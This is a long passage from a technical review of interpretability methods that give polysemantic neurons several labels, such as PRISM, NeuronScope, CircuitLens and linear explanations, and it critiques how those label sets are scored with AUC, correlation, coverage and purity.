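For each neuron in the second-to-last layer of several ResNet models, Dreyer and colleagues computed this attribution vector for the 100 images that activated the neuron most, then used *k*-means on the vectors to split the images into two groups. They call each group a virtual neuron. One neuron's images separated into lipsticks and boars, and another's into hairy dogs and mazes. A new image can be assigned to the group whose centre is closest to its attribution vector, so someone who had labelled both groups could tell which label applies.

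They evaluated the groups using CLIP, a model that represents images so that similar ones are close together. Grouping by attribution separated the images better than grouping by whole-layer activations. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, whole-layer activations exaggerated the difference between pictures that happened to include boats or aeroplanes.

This test uses visual similarity as the ground truth, so grouping by cause can score well only where it agrees with grouping by appearance. If an image version of neuron A had one cause and two kinds of picture, the test would penalize the method for correctly putting both kinds in one group.

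In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) trace causes through several layers of a language model with a method called CircuitLens. The method labels transcoder features instead of neurons, because features are sparse and each activation has only a few contributors.

1. Sample 100 texts that activate the feature, from weak to strong, with extra weight on the rare strong ones.
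2. For each text, calculate how much every earlier feature and attention head contributed, and keep the contributors that stand out.
3. Drop contributors that appear in only a few of the texts.
4. Cluster the texts by how many contributors they share.
5. Have an explainer describe each cluster from the tokens that mattered, with the rest of the text hidden.
6. Have the explainer merge these descriptions into one label of under 30 words.

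In step 2, the contribution of an earlier feature at token $t$ is

$$c[t] = z[t]\;\big(d \cdot J[t] \cdot r\big) ,$$

where $z[t]$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d$ is its output vector and $r$ is the reading vector of the feature under study. The matrix $J[t]$ accounts for what the layers in between do to the signal, with attention patterns and other nonlinear steps held fixed. For an attention head, the contribution from an earlier token is the attention paid to that token times how well the information the head moves from it matches $r$.

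If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets of contributors for two texts, step 4 measures their similarity as

$$J(S_1,S_2) = \frac{|S_1\cap S_2|}{|S_1\cup S_2|} .$$

This is the Jaccard similarity, which is unrelated to the matrix $J[t]$. The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, groups texts that have enough close neighbours and labels the rest as outliers.

One feature shows why knowing the causes of an activation can help an explainer. In one of its clusters, the feature fires on "and", "our", "in" and "the", which suggest no meaning by themselves. The earlier features that contribute to these activations include ones for limbs, joints and bone disease. When a text stops at "flexion in", the model continues with "knee". The feature appears to predict that a body part comes next, but an explainer shown only the highlighted words would have to guess this.

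Step 6 combines the meanings into one phrase, which is odd for a method that separates them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tell the explainer to include all the major elements, so a second meaning is more likely to appear in the label than if the examples hadn't been clustered. Still, a reader can't tell which part of the label belongs to which cluster, and the pipeline gives the whole label one set of scores.

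They compared these labels with labels from a standard pipeline based on top exemplars, in ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. With the same 2.3 billion tokens of text, CircuitLens labels scored higher in every layer on clarity, which measures whether texts written from the label activate the feature more than ordinary text does. The scores were 0.80 against 0.49 in layer 0, and 0.43 against 0.36 in layer 25. On purity, which measures whether the feature is active only on texts that fit the label, CircuitLens scored higher in five layers and lower in the other five. As well as grouping the texts, CircuitLens hides irrelevant tokens and uses different prompts, so these scores don't isolate the benefit of grouping by cause.

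CircuitLens beat the standard pipeline on clarity in only four layers when the texts were sampled from the whole range of activations. That sample came from just 24 million tokens, so the lower scores may reflect the smaller corpus, the weaker activations or both.

### What the alternatives cost

Grouping by topic requires only the texts and the neuron's activations on them, while attribution requires the model's weights and its internal activations for every exemplar. Attribution therefore cannot be used on models available only through an interface that returns text. Foote's version needs only one forward pass per text and took a few hours on a single GPU for all of GPT-2 Small. PURE adds a partial backward pass for each exemplar.

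CircuitLens takes about 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 features, after a one-time 5 hours to record activations, and it needs trained transcoders. At that rate, processing one side of each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 3,700 GPU-hours, and both sides would take about 7,300. The actual totals would probably be higher, because the Llama model is about three times the size of Gemma-2-2B and its neurons are not sparse. For comparison, Transluce used 2,891 GPU-hours to score its labels for the same neurons.

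Grouping by level takes much less work, but someone has to choose the boundaries. La Rosa and colleagues used five bands because adding more mostly produced the same labels again, and they acknowledge that the labels depend heavily on how the clustering algorithm divides the scale. Haider and colleagues chose 2.5 standard deviations, and the PRISM team chose quarters. None of these boundaries is known to match a change in how the model processes activations.

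Grouping by cause also depends on the settings used. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that fires on colour words, mostly for clothing. At a distance setting of 0.7, they got one cluster for white clothes and another for green or black boxes and bags, with white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock as outliers. At 0.8, all the texts formed one cluster, which they considered the clearer interpretation. They found an average of 1.05 clusters per feature in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7. They interpret the layer 7 figure as clear polysemanticity, but some of those clusters could come from splitting a single concept, as happened with the colour feature at 0.7.

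The same setting can also merge unrelated texts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues noticed a few earlier features that contribute to almost every text, and step 3 removes only rare contributors. Suppose two texts have six contributors each and share only three, all of them these common features. Their similarity is 3/9, or 0.33. If the setting of 0.7 is a limit on one minus the similarity, the two texts count as neighbours even though they share no specific cause.

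## How should several labels for one neuron be scored?

There are three ways to score a set of labels: report the best label's score, average the scores of all the labels, or combine the labels' predictions and score the combination. PRISM reports the first two, and NeuronScope scores each label separately. Only the third tests whether the labels together describe the neuron better than one of them does alone.

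### Writing texts to fit a label

The evaluation in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* doesn't use a simulator. For each label, it has four steps.

1. Ask Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 10 texts that include whatever the label describes.
2. Run the model on these texts and on 1,000 control texts, drawn at random from a large collection called Cosmopedia.
3. Average the neuron's activation over each text.
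4. Compare every written text with every control text, and count how often the written one has the higher average.

If $a_i$ is the average activation on written text $i$ and $b_j$ the average on control text $j$, the score is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{10\cdot 1000}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{1000}\mathbf 1[a_i > b_j] .$$

An AUC of 1 means that every written text activates the neuron more than every control does, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the written texts activate the neuron less than ordinary text does. The result depends on how well Gemini follows the label, not on a simulator's skill. The averaging in step 3 disadvantages labels for single words, as does PRISM's choice of excerpts.

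The team compared PRISM's five labels with one label from an earlier method. They used OpenAI's label for GPT-2 XL and, for the other models, a label from a 2025 method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that also accounts for a unit's effect on the model's output. The last two columns are for sparse autoencoder features, not neurons.

| AUC | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small features | Gemma 2 features |
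|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Earlier method, one label | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

PRISM's best label scores much better than the single label for both sets of neurons, about the same on the GPT-2 Small features, and worse on the Gemma features. PRISM's average label scores about the same as OpenAI's label on GPT-2 XL and worse than the single label everywhere else, although the gap on Llama is small compared with the uncertainty.

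If five labels average 0.65 and the best scores 0.85, the other four average 0.60. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.47, which is slightly worse than chance.

### Why the best of five starts ahead

Comparing the best of five labels with a single label is unfair, because the five get five chances to be lucky. Ten texts are few enough for luck to matter. For a label that has nothing to do with the neuron, with $m$ written texts and $n$ controls, the standard error of the AUC is

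$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,m\,n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1011}{120{,}000}} \approx 0.092 .$$

Almost all of this error comes from the ten written texts. Unlimited controls would only reduce it to 0.091, while 100 written texts would reduce it to 0.03.

The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. So the best of five labels unrelated to the neuron would have an average AUC of about $0.5 + 1.16\times 0.092 \approx 0.61$.

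The labels that the PRISM team borrowed from other GPT-2 XL neurons score higher still, at 0.65 for the best and 0.52 on average. The best score probably exceeds 0.61 because the ten texts written for one label share a subject and a style, and a neuron may happen to respond strongly to these even if the label was written for a different neuron.

This control makes the comparison fair because the real and borrowed labels both get five chances. The real labels reach 0.85 and the borrowed ones 0.65, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.78–0.91 and 0.56–0.74) don't overlap. The averages, 0.65 and 0.52, also differ clearly. PRISM's labels for GPT-2 XL therefore carry information about their neurons.

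The evidence for Llama is much weaker. The team reports no borrowed-label control for it. If borrowed labels scored as they did in GPT-2 XL, PRISM's average of 0.52 would be no better than theirs. PRISM's best score of 0.71 would be only slightly higher than their 0.65, which falls within the confidence interval for PRISM's score (0.63–0.78).

Neither result shows that sorting the exemplars into groups helped. To test that, one would ask the explainer for five candidate labels from the same undivided exemplars, score them on written texts in the same way, and take the best. Suppose the candidates averaged 0.64, like OpenAI's labels. If they differed only because of chance variation in the ten texts, the best would average about 0.75. If they differed as much as PRISM's five labels do, the best would average 0.84, and PRISM's advantage would almost disappear. Candidates written from the same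 exemplars are probably more alike than PRISM's labels, so the actual average for the best may be between 0.75 and 0.84.

Another easy improvement would be to choose the best label on one batch of ten texts and report its score on a second batch. We can roughly estimate the effect by assuming normal distributions and subtracting the sampling error from the spread of the scores. The best borrowed label's score would fall from 0.65 to about 0.56, and the score of PRISM's best label from 0.85 to about 0.79. The second batch would add about three minutes per neuron.

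### Scores that don't notice a missing meaning

Even with these controls, AUC wouldn't show whether five labels describe five different things. Suppose the neuron that responds equally often to weekdays and to kitchen tools always activates more on texts about either than on control texts.

| Label set | Best AUC | Average AUC | Share of the neuron's activations described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 1 | 1 | Half |
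| Weekdays, in five different wordings | 1 | 1 | Half |
| Weekdays; kitchen tools | 1 | 1 | All |
| Weekdays; kitchen tools; three unrelated labels | 1 | 0.7 | All |

The best AUC is the same for all four sets. The average AUC falls when some labels are wrong, but it doesn't rise when a set includes the second meaning or fall when a set repeats the same one. The set that repeats one meaning five times therefore has a higher average than the set that includes both meanings and three mistakes.

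Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for blind spots like this one. They describe every metric as a comparison between a list of the neuron's activations on each input and a list of whether each input fits the label. Each test starts with a correct label and alters the second list. The missing-labels test deletes half of the matches at random, as if the label were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds about as many false matches as there were true ones, as if the label were too broad. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably on more than 90% of neurons in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ideal ones.

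The table gives the share of real neurons, from image and language models, on which the score fell.

| Metric | Half the matches deleted | False matches added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| AUC, in PRISM's form | 53% | 100% |
| Correlation, on a mix of top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, on random inputs only | 99% | 100% |
| Overlap (IoU) | 94% | 100% |

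The first test matters most for polysemantic neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues note that if a neuron responds to A or B and its label mentions only A, the label is too narrow in this sense. PRISM's form of AUC and its second metric, which compares average activations on the written texts and on the controls, each detect this on barely half of the neurons.

It is easy to see why for an ideal neuron that is either on or off. Suppose that it is on for a fraction $p$ of inputs and the label covers half of them. Every input that fits the label has the neuron on. Among the others, a fraction of about $p/2$ also has it on, and each comparison with one of those is a tie, which counts as half. So

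$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1-\tfrac12\cdot\frac{p/2}{1-p/2}\approx 1-\frac p4 .$$

If the neuron is on for one input in a thousand, a label that leaves out half of its meaning lowers the AUC by only 0.00025. But the overlap score falls from 1 to 0.5, and the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71.

PRISM's choice of metric is reasonable, though, because some of the control texts will mention weekdays by chance, and the test counts them as texts that don't fit the label. This makes the list of matches incomplete, and a metric that passed the missing-labels test would therefore lower a good label's score. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a model judge the control texts as well, or combining the written texts with a second test that measures recall on natural text. Huang and colleagues used the second approach in their audit of OpenAI's labels.

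AUC ignores missing meanings, which is useful when scoring a single label in a set because no one label has to cover everything. This becomes a problem only when the best or average AUC is used to score the whole set.

### What NeuronScope's scores compare

*NeuronScope* uses correlation, which is sensitive to missing meanings. It reports scores for four layers in each of three models, with and without the final step in which GPT-4o rewrites each label.

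| Model | Without rewriting | With rewriting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.06–0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.10 |

The baseline in this experiment is NeuronScope without the rewriting, so it has the same groups and the same number of labels. The experiment shows that feedback raises label scores, but it doesn't test whether several labels are better than one. The paper nonetheless presents the result as an improvement over methods that write a label in a single pass. An appendix lists labels from NeuronScope and Transluce's method side by side for some Llama neurons, but without scores.

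Some of the gain may also be luck, since the rewriting step keeps the candidates that score highest on held-out texts. The paper describes only one held-out set, so it probably used the same texts for the final scores. When Transluce checked its best-of-25 labels on fresh texts, the scores differed by 0.04 on average, which is close to NeuronScope's entire gain on Llama.

These figures are also not comparable with Transluce's 0.61, which comes from random neurons, while *NeuronScope* chose the most frequently active ones. *NeuronScope* defines the score of a single label but doesn't explain how it combines the scores of several labels into one score for the neuron.

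That last detail matters because correlation penalises a label for being one of several. Suppose again that a neuron is either on or off, is rarely on, and has $K$ separate meanings that are equally common. A perfect label for one meaning would have a correlation with the neuron of only about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K} ,$$

or 0.71 with two meanings and 0.45 with five, if the test covers all of the neuron's activations. NeuronScope gives Llama's neurons about twice as many labels as it gives Gemma's or Qwen's, and Llama's scores are lower in every layer. Llama's labels may be worse, or each may simply be responsible for a smaller part of its neuron.

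### Scoring the labels together

The alternative is to predict the activations from each label, combine the predictions, and correlate the result with the real activations. Suppose a neuron has three labels, and its activations on five tokens are 8, 0, −6, 0 and 7. Each label predicts a nonzero activation at one token and zero at the rest.

| Label | Prediction | Score alone | Score of the other two, summed |
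|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 at the first token | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| B | 8 at the fifth token | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| C | −7 at the third token | 0.76 | 0.91 |

No label scores above 0.76, and the average is 0.62. But the three predictions add up to 9, 0, −7, 0 and 8, which correlate at about 1.00 with the real activations. Labels with mediocre individual scores can therefore together describe a neuron almost perfectly.

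The last column shows how much each label contributes. Removing A lowers the score the most (by 0.21) and removing C lowers it the least (by 0.09), although C has the highest score by itself. A and B already predict that the third token will be below average, so C adds less to the combined score than it scores alone.

A joint score also falls when a label is wrong or redundant. If a fourth label wrongly predicts 8 at the fourth token, the joint score falls to 0.86, while the best single score stays at 0.76. If the fourth label instead repeats A in other words, the predictions at the first token sum to 18 and the joint score falls to 0.94. Using only the strongest prediction at each token would avoid this double counting, but the repeated label would then leave the score unchanged, so the score couldn't be used to detect the redundancy.

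A positive and a negative label could be scored together by running the simulator once for each and subtracting the negative label's prediction from the positive label's. The two predictions need different scales because the simulator outputs values from 0 to 10 regardless of the neuron's real range. In OLMo's "well" neuron, 10 would stand for 18.63 on the positive side and for −3.66 on the negative side. Without separate scales, the weak side would count as much as the strong one. Transluce and the PRISM and NeuronScope papers do not report a joint score.

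The choice of test texts still matters. When Oikarinen and colleagues added false matches, correlation on a mix of top and random inputs fell for only 60% of neurons. A large label set is likely to include labels that match texts where the neuron is inactive, so a joint score needs plenty of ordinary text to detect them.

### Labels with weights

Joint scoring already exists for image models. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, with further terms. The predicted activation on image $x$ is

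$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x) ,$$

where $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that a person would find concept $c_i$ in the image. A model that compares images with text estimates this probability.

They first fit a sparse regression from thousands of possible concepts to the neuron's activations. A greedy search then adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and refits the weights after each addition. It stops early if the next concept doesn't improve the prediction enough. The final score is the correlation between $s(x)$ and the real activations on held-out images. A different model estimates the probabilities for this test. For networks trained on ImageNet, the test covers 10,000 images and gives no extra weight to the top ones.

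| Neurons | Best earlier method, one label | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, second-to-last layer | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ViT-B/16, last MLP block | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, last MLP block | 0.05 | 0.22 |

ViT models are transformers that process images, so the last two rows concern MLP neurons. This comparison also sets several concepts against one label, but it is fairer than PRISM's. The test images are new, so the weighted sum's score can't be raised by picking the concept that happens to score best afterward. The earlier methods have a different disadvantage, because they were designed to describe only a neuron's highest activations and this test covers the whole range.

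Neuron 136 of ResNet-50 activates most strongly on images of snow and skiing, and less strongly on dog-like animals. The earlier methods found only the first meaning, while the extra terms in the weighted sum allowed it to include both.

Even so, these descriptions leave out most of what the neurons do. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations of ResNet-50's neurons with predicted ones, the weighted sums scored 0.07 and the best earlier method scored 0.02, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and a constant prediction scores 0.

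Weights would suit gated neurons, since a label for the negative side could have a negative weight. They also handle overlapping labels. If "dog" and "pet" both apply to an image, the regression fits weights whose sum is about right. But a reader can't interpret one weight without looking at the others.

### Coverage and false alarms

A simpler joint test measures only coverage, the share of the neuron's strong activations that fit at least one label. Coverage is recall for the whole set of labels. Feldhus and Kopf describe coverage and precision as the two things such tests are meant to measure.

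Adding labels raises coverage whether or not the labels are right. If five unrelated labels each independently fit 10% of the texts, at least one of them will fit $1-0.9^5$, or 41%, of the texts. Coverage therefore needs the same control as PRISM's AUC, a comparison with an equal number of labels taken from other neurons.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. In detection and fuzzing, two scoring methods from Paulo and colleagues (2024), a model judges whether a text would activate the unit instead of predicting a number. One could count a yes for any label as a yes for the set. If, for each of five labels, the model wrongly answers yes on 5% of texts that don't activate the unit, and the errors are independent, the set will be wrong on about 23% of those texts.

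*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* gives a formula such as "A or B" a single overlap score (intersection over union), so the score accounts for both kinds of error. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts activate the weekday neuron, ten for each meaning.

| Label set | Texts that fit | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 10 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Weekdays; kitchen tools | 20 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| Weekdays; kitchen tools; a wrong label that fits 10 silent texts | 30 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
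| Everyday nouns | 600 | 20/600 = 0.03 |

The drawback is that every activation has to count as either on or off, so a label set gets no credit for predicting which texts activate the neuron weakly and which strongly. The threshold also determines which activations the labels need to cover. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found that the images in the top 0.2% of a neuron's activations account for only 1.5% of its effect on the network's predictions, and those in the top 10% for 31%. A label set could therefore cover every top activation and still leave most of the neuron's effect undescribed.

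Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, avoid choosing a threshold. Their evaluation has four scores, two of which are especially relevant to label sets. The first is clarity, which resembles PRISM's AUC:

$$\text{clarity} = |\,2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1\,| .$$

Clarity doesn't depend on sign, so AUCs of 0.85 and 0.15 both give a clarity of 0.70. This helps with a gated neuron, because a label for its negative side can score well. But with two labels split by polarity, it hides a serious mistake. Swapping the labels for the two sides of the coast neuron would not change their clarity scores.

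The second is purity, for which GPT-4o-mini judges how well natural texts fit the label. Puri and colleagues rank the texts from highest to lowest activation and, at each text that fits, calculate the share of texts up to that point that fit. Purity is the average of these shares. If texts about weekdays and kitchen tools alternate at the top of the list, the label "names of weekdays" will have a purity of about 0.5, but counting texts that fit either meaning will bring purity close to 1. Puri and colleagues explicitly allow a description to cover several unrelated topics, so purity can score a whole set of labels without modification.

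They tested Transluce's labels on 1,000 random units in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many labels had high simulation scores but low purity, and the top tenth by simulation score had lower purity than the sample as a whole. This is further evidence that a label can score well in simulation while missing some of a unit's meanings. Labels from their own pipeline had higher purity, but they had used FADE to improve that pipeline's prompts.

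Low purity doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, though Puri and colleagues interpret it that way for one of their example features. The label "names of weekdays" would also have low purity for a neuron that responds to every kind of date, but that neuron might need one broader label rather than several separate ones.

### When to stop adding labels

If extra labels aren't penalized, a pipeline can keep adding them until some happen to fit. Oikarinen and Weng set a minimum improvement, or tolerance, that each additional concept must meet. The number of concepts can therefore vary between neurons, whereas PRISM fixes it at five.

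A search that adds labels one at a time can stop too early, however. In the example with five tokens, a search that sums the predictions would begin with C, which has the highest score alone. Adding A would raise the score only from 0.76 to 0.84, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the search would stop at C, although all three labels together score 1.00.

With only a few labels, one can avoid this by trying every combination and subtracting a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each label:

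$$J(S) = \rho(S) - \lambda\,|S| ,$$

where $\rho(S)$ is the joint correlation of label set $S$ and $|S|$ is the number of labels in it. In the example, the best single label scores 0.76, the best pair (A and B) 0.91 and all three 1.00. A penalty below about 0.09 keeps all three labels, one between about 0.09 and 0.15 keeps two, and a higher one keeps only C.

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how the labels will be used. Someone looking for every input that might activate a neuron will accept more labels than someone who has to read descriptions of a thousand neurons. Fixing the number of labels is a simpler way to compare pipelines. One could take the five labels from PRISM and five from an explainer that read the same exemplars without grouping them, combine each set in the same way, and score both sets on fresh texts. If the grouped labels had the higher joint score, the improvement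 would come from the grouping and not from having more labels.

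## Do the labels recover the meanings that the neuron mixes?

Even a perfect joint score doesn't guarantee that each label matches one of the neuron's meanings. Suppose a pipeline produced two labels for the neuron that responds to weekdays and kitchen tools: "Monday to Wednesday, and saucepans" and "Thursday to Sunday, and every other kitchen tool". Together they would predict the activations exactly, but neither would describe just one of the neuron's meanings.

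The labels recover the neuron's meanings only if each label names something that activates the neuron, different labels name different things, and together they cover all the major meanings. Most of the available evidence is about whether the labels differ from one another.

### How different are the five labels?

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* introduces a polysemanticity score for this purpose. A sentence encoder turns a neuron's five labels into embeddings $s_1,\dots,s_5$, and the score is the average cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs:

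$$P = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\frac{s_i\cdot s_j}{\lVert s_i\rVert\,\lVert s_j\rVert}.$$

The name is confusing because a *low* score means the labels differ a lot, which suggests a polysemantic neuron. The paper reverses the direction in one passage. By this measure, the sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 are the least polysemantic of the four sets of units the PRISM team studied. The scores do not consistently rise or fall from early to late layers.

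We can't tell from the score how many meanings a neuron has. Suppose two labels for the same meaning have a similarity of 0.9, and two labels for different meanings have a similarity of 0.3.

| How the five labels divide | Pairs with the same meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 10 | 0.90 |
| Two meanings, with four labels and one | 6 | 0.66 |
| Two meanings, with three labels and two | 4 | 0.54 |
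| Five meanings | 0 | 0.30 |

The two middle rows could describe the same neuron. Its score would depend on whether *k*-means gave the second meaning one group or two.

As a baseline for unrelated labels, PRISM gave each unit five labels taken at random from other units. In most of the models, the labels in these random sets were clearly less similar to each other than those in the real sets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the exception. Its real sets had low similarity scores in all three layers tested, often close to those of the random sets.

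The PRISM paper concludes that Llama's labels are probably more diverse than those of the other models. That seems right about the labels, but there are two possible explanations. Each neuron might respond to five unrelated things that PRISM labelled correctly, or most of the labels might be wrong, since wrong labels also have little in common.

The AUC scores help decide between these explanations. AUC barely penalises a label for covering only part of what a neuron does, so five correct labels for a very mixed neuron should all score well above chance. PRISM's labels for Llama average 0.52, which suggests that many of them are poor. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the test puts labels for single words at a disadvantage, and a neuron could have one or two good labels among several bad ones. Calculating the similarity only among labels that score clearly higher on AUC than borrowed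 labels could give a better answer. If those labels still differed, polysemanticity would be the more likely explanation.

Some labels printed in the paper also raise doubts about the groups of excerpts they describe. One label for GPT-2 XL lists the health benefits of avocado, color testing tools, teriyaki chicken wings, hemorrhoid treatments and baking trout, among other things. Gemini seems to have found nothing that the excerpts share and listed their subjects instead. Such a label will rarely resemble the neuron's other four, so a failure to find a pattern can make the neuron look more polysemantic.

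Comparing the examples directly avoids this problem. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a measure that sorts the embeddings of a unit's examples into two groups and compares the sums of the two groups. A unit with one meaning also gets two groups, but their sums will be similar, so its polysemanticity score will be low. The measure doesn't distinguish two meanings from five, and it still depends on the encoder. Foote suggests that his neuron embeddings, which weight the input by the neuron's own weights, could provide better measures of polysemanticity for sparse autoencoder features.

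The PRISM team also compared its score with a person's judgement. A co-author looked at six cases, each with five groups of excerpts in the same form Gemini had received. The co-author labelled each group without seeing Gemini's labels, then rated how polysemantic the unit seemed on an 11-point scale. The paper reports a "high correlation" between these ratings and the scores but gives no coefficient. With only six cases, even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.98.

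The paper prints two of the six cases. In one, the person and Gemini both described units of time in almost every group. In the other, both found a mixture that included special occasions and US presidents, but the person also mentioned separation and encryption, while Gemini mentioned recollection and personal experiences. Two readers can therefore agree that a neuron is mixed but disagree about some of its meanings. The check also can't show whether the groups were right, because the person received them ready-made.

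### What does the number of labels measure?

*NeuronScope* uses the number of labels to measure how many distinct concepts a neuron has. By that measure, Llama's neurons have about twice as many concepts as those of Gemma and Qwen. The comparison is meaningful only if the labels describe separate things, which they often don't.

For instance, the three labels for Llama's "Rolla" neuron are nested, so one of them is enough. If the neuron activates even on obscure villages, the label for any populated place is enough. If it activates on university towns such as Rolla and Stillwater but not on villages, that label is too broad, and the label for towns with notable institutions is enough. If it activates only on Rolla, the town's name is enough.

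The paper's comparison with the method of Choi and colleagues includes four more Llama neurons. The table shortens all the labels.

| Neuron (layer/number) | Single label from the earlier method | NeuronScope's three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5/10873 | Brand names and trademarks, including inside web addresses | Core part of a compound brand or domain name; brand names that blend two words; names in camel case |
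| 10/6064 | "Common", "traits", "types" and "thread", for shared characteristics | "Traits", for unifying features; "common", for shared attributes; any reference to shared features |
| 20/7122 | "Is", "be" and "it" in statements, explanations and instructions | Verbs of necessity; "is", "be" or "it" in descriptions; "be" as a main verb |
| 10/12241 | Words for sequences or pairings, such as "series" and "combo" | Instructions to follow in order; "combo", for a pair of video-game items; "succession" |

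Almost every label in the last column rewords the single label next to it or covers part of it. The camel-case label comes closest to adding a meaning, because it extends to technical names in programming. The label about video-game items is so narrow that it may describe a single exemplar. NeuronScope may separate unrelated meanings in other neurons, but these five were presumably chosen to show what the method adds.

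The number of meanings a neuron has also depends on how finely one divides them. A neuron that responds to weekdays, months, saucepans and knives could have four meanings, or two if one groups them as calendar words and kitchen tools. Barez and colleagues describe polysemantic neurons as responding to concepts that "appear unrelated from a human perspective", so the right number depends partly on what people consider related. They also note that a model may use concepts that don't match human ones.

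A pipeline's settings, such as the 0.81 similarity threshold in Describe-and-Dissect, determine this choice. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), the paper behind that method, includes a neuron with labels for polka dots, metal textures, and mostly black and white textures. A picture of black and white polka dots would fit more than one of these labels. Labels can therefore pass a similarity threshold because they describe different properties of the same images, even if the neuron responds to only one kind of image.

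A less arbitrary test of whether two labels belong together would take the narrowest description that covers both and check whether the neuron also responds to *other* things that fit it. For weekdays and months, that description might be "calendar words". If the neuron also activates on "fortnight" and "decade", the two labels are probably parts of one broader meaning. For weekdays and kitchen tools, it might be "everyday nouns". If the neuron doesn't activate on "chair" or "sock", there is good reason to keep two labels. Five labels form only ten pairs, so the test wouldn't need many texts, but neither PRISM nor NeuronScope includes it.

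### Could the groups arise by chance?

A clustering algorithm that has to produce groups will do so even when the examples have no separate meanings. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar try to correct for this with their Polysemanticity Index. They apply it to the image classifier ResNet-50, treating each channel as a neuron.

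1. Find the 50 image patches that activate a channel most, and use CLIP to turn them into embeddings.
2. Sort the embeddings into two, three, four and five groups with *k*-means, and keep the number of groups that gives the best separation.
3. Calculate three scores for these groups, and compare each with its values on 20 randomised versions of the data.
4. Multiply the three results.

The first score, $S$, measures how well separated the groups are. If $a$ is a patch's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other group, the patch's silhouette is

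$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and $S$ is the average over all patches. The second score, $Q$, measures how much a patch's group reveals about the class of the image it came from, with 0 for nothing and 1 for a perfect match. For the third, $D$, the method takes each group's average embedding and finds the two text prompts closest to it, out of 1,602. $D$ is the average gap in similarity between the closest prompt and the runner-up, so it is high when every group has one clear name.

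To calibrate a score $X$, Gupta and Kumar subtract its average $\mu$ on the randomised data, divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat X = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(X-\mu)/\sigma}}, \qquad \mathrm{PSI} = \hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D .$$

A channel at chance on all three scores gets $0.5^3$, or 0.125. Gupta and Kumar compare the multiplication to a logical "and", but it is less strict. A channel at chance on one score can still get about 0.5 if it is far above chance on the other two. That is higher than the $0.73^3$, or 0.39, for a channel one standard deviation above chance on all three.

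The index separated real channels from randomised data with an AUC of 0.987 in layer 4, the deeper of the two layers studied, and 0.940 in layer 3. (The results section gives 0.599 for layer 4, which must be an error because the table and introduction contradict it.) Channels in layer 4 scored much higher overall. One of them responds to columns and foliage in almost equal parts. A lower-scoring channel responds consistently to dog faces.

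It is less clear that the index uses the right chance baseline. For $S$, the randomised versions come from rotating all 50 embeddings together. A rotation preserves every distance, so the silhouettes should stay the same, and this procedure can't show what values to expect by chance. Yet the paper reports that $S$ alone perfectly distinguishes real from randomised channels in layer 4, so the code may do something different. A better baseline would use points drawn from a single cloud with the same overall spread, because *k*-means will find moderately separated groups there too.

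The other two scores have sensible randomisations but don't test whether the groups are unrelated. If a dog-face channel's patches fell into two groups by breed, and the classes included both breeds, $Q$ would be high. $D$ never compares one group with another, so it could also be high for two groups that are both clearly closest to "dog". A high index is therefore some evidence that the groups are coherent and easy to name, but the channel could still have only one meaning.

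Most of the high-scoring channels in layer 4 had two or three groups, which Gupta and Kumar interpret as a sign that polysemantic neurons usually combine only a few concepts. The method makes this result likely, however. It never considers one group or more than five, and the silhouette often favours a coarse division. Take four equally common kinds of patch that form two pairs. Patches of the same kind are 0.1 apart on average, those of paired kinds 0.3, and the rest 0.8. With four groups, the silhouette is

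$$\frac{0.3-0.1}{0.3}\approx 0.67 .$$

With two groups, the average distance within a group is 0.2, and the silhouette is

$$\frac{0.8-0.2}{0.8}=0.75 ,$$

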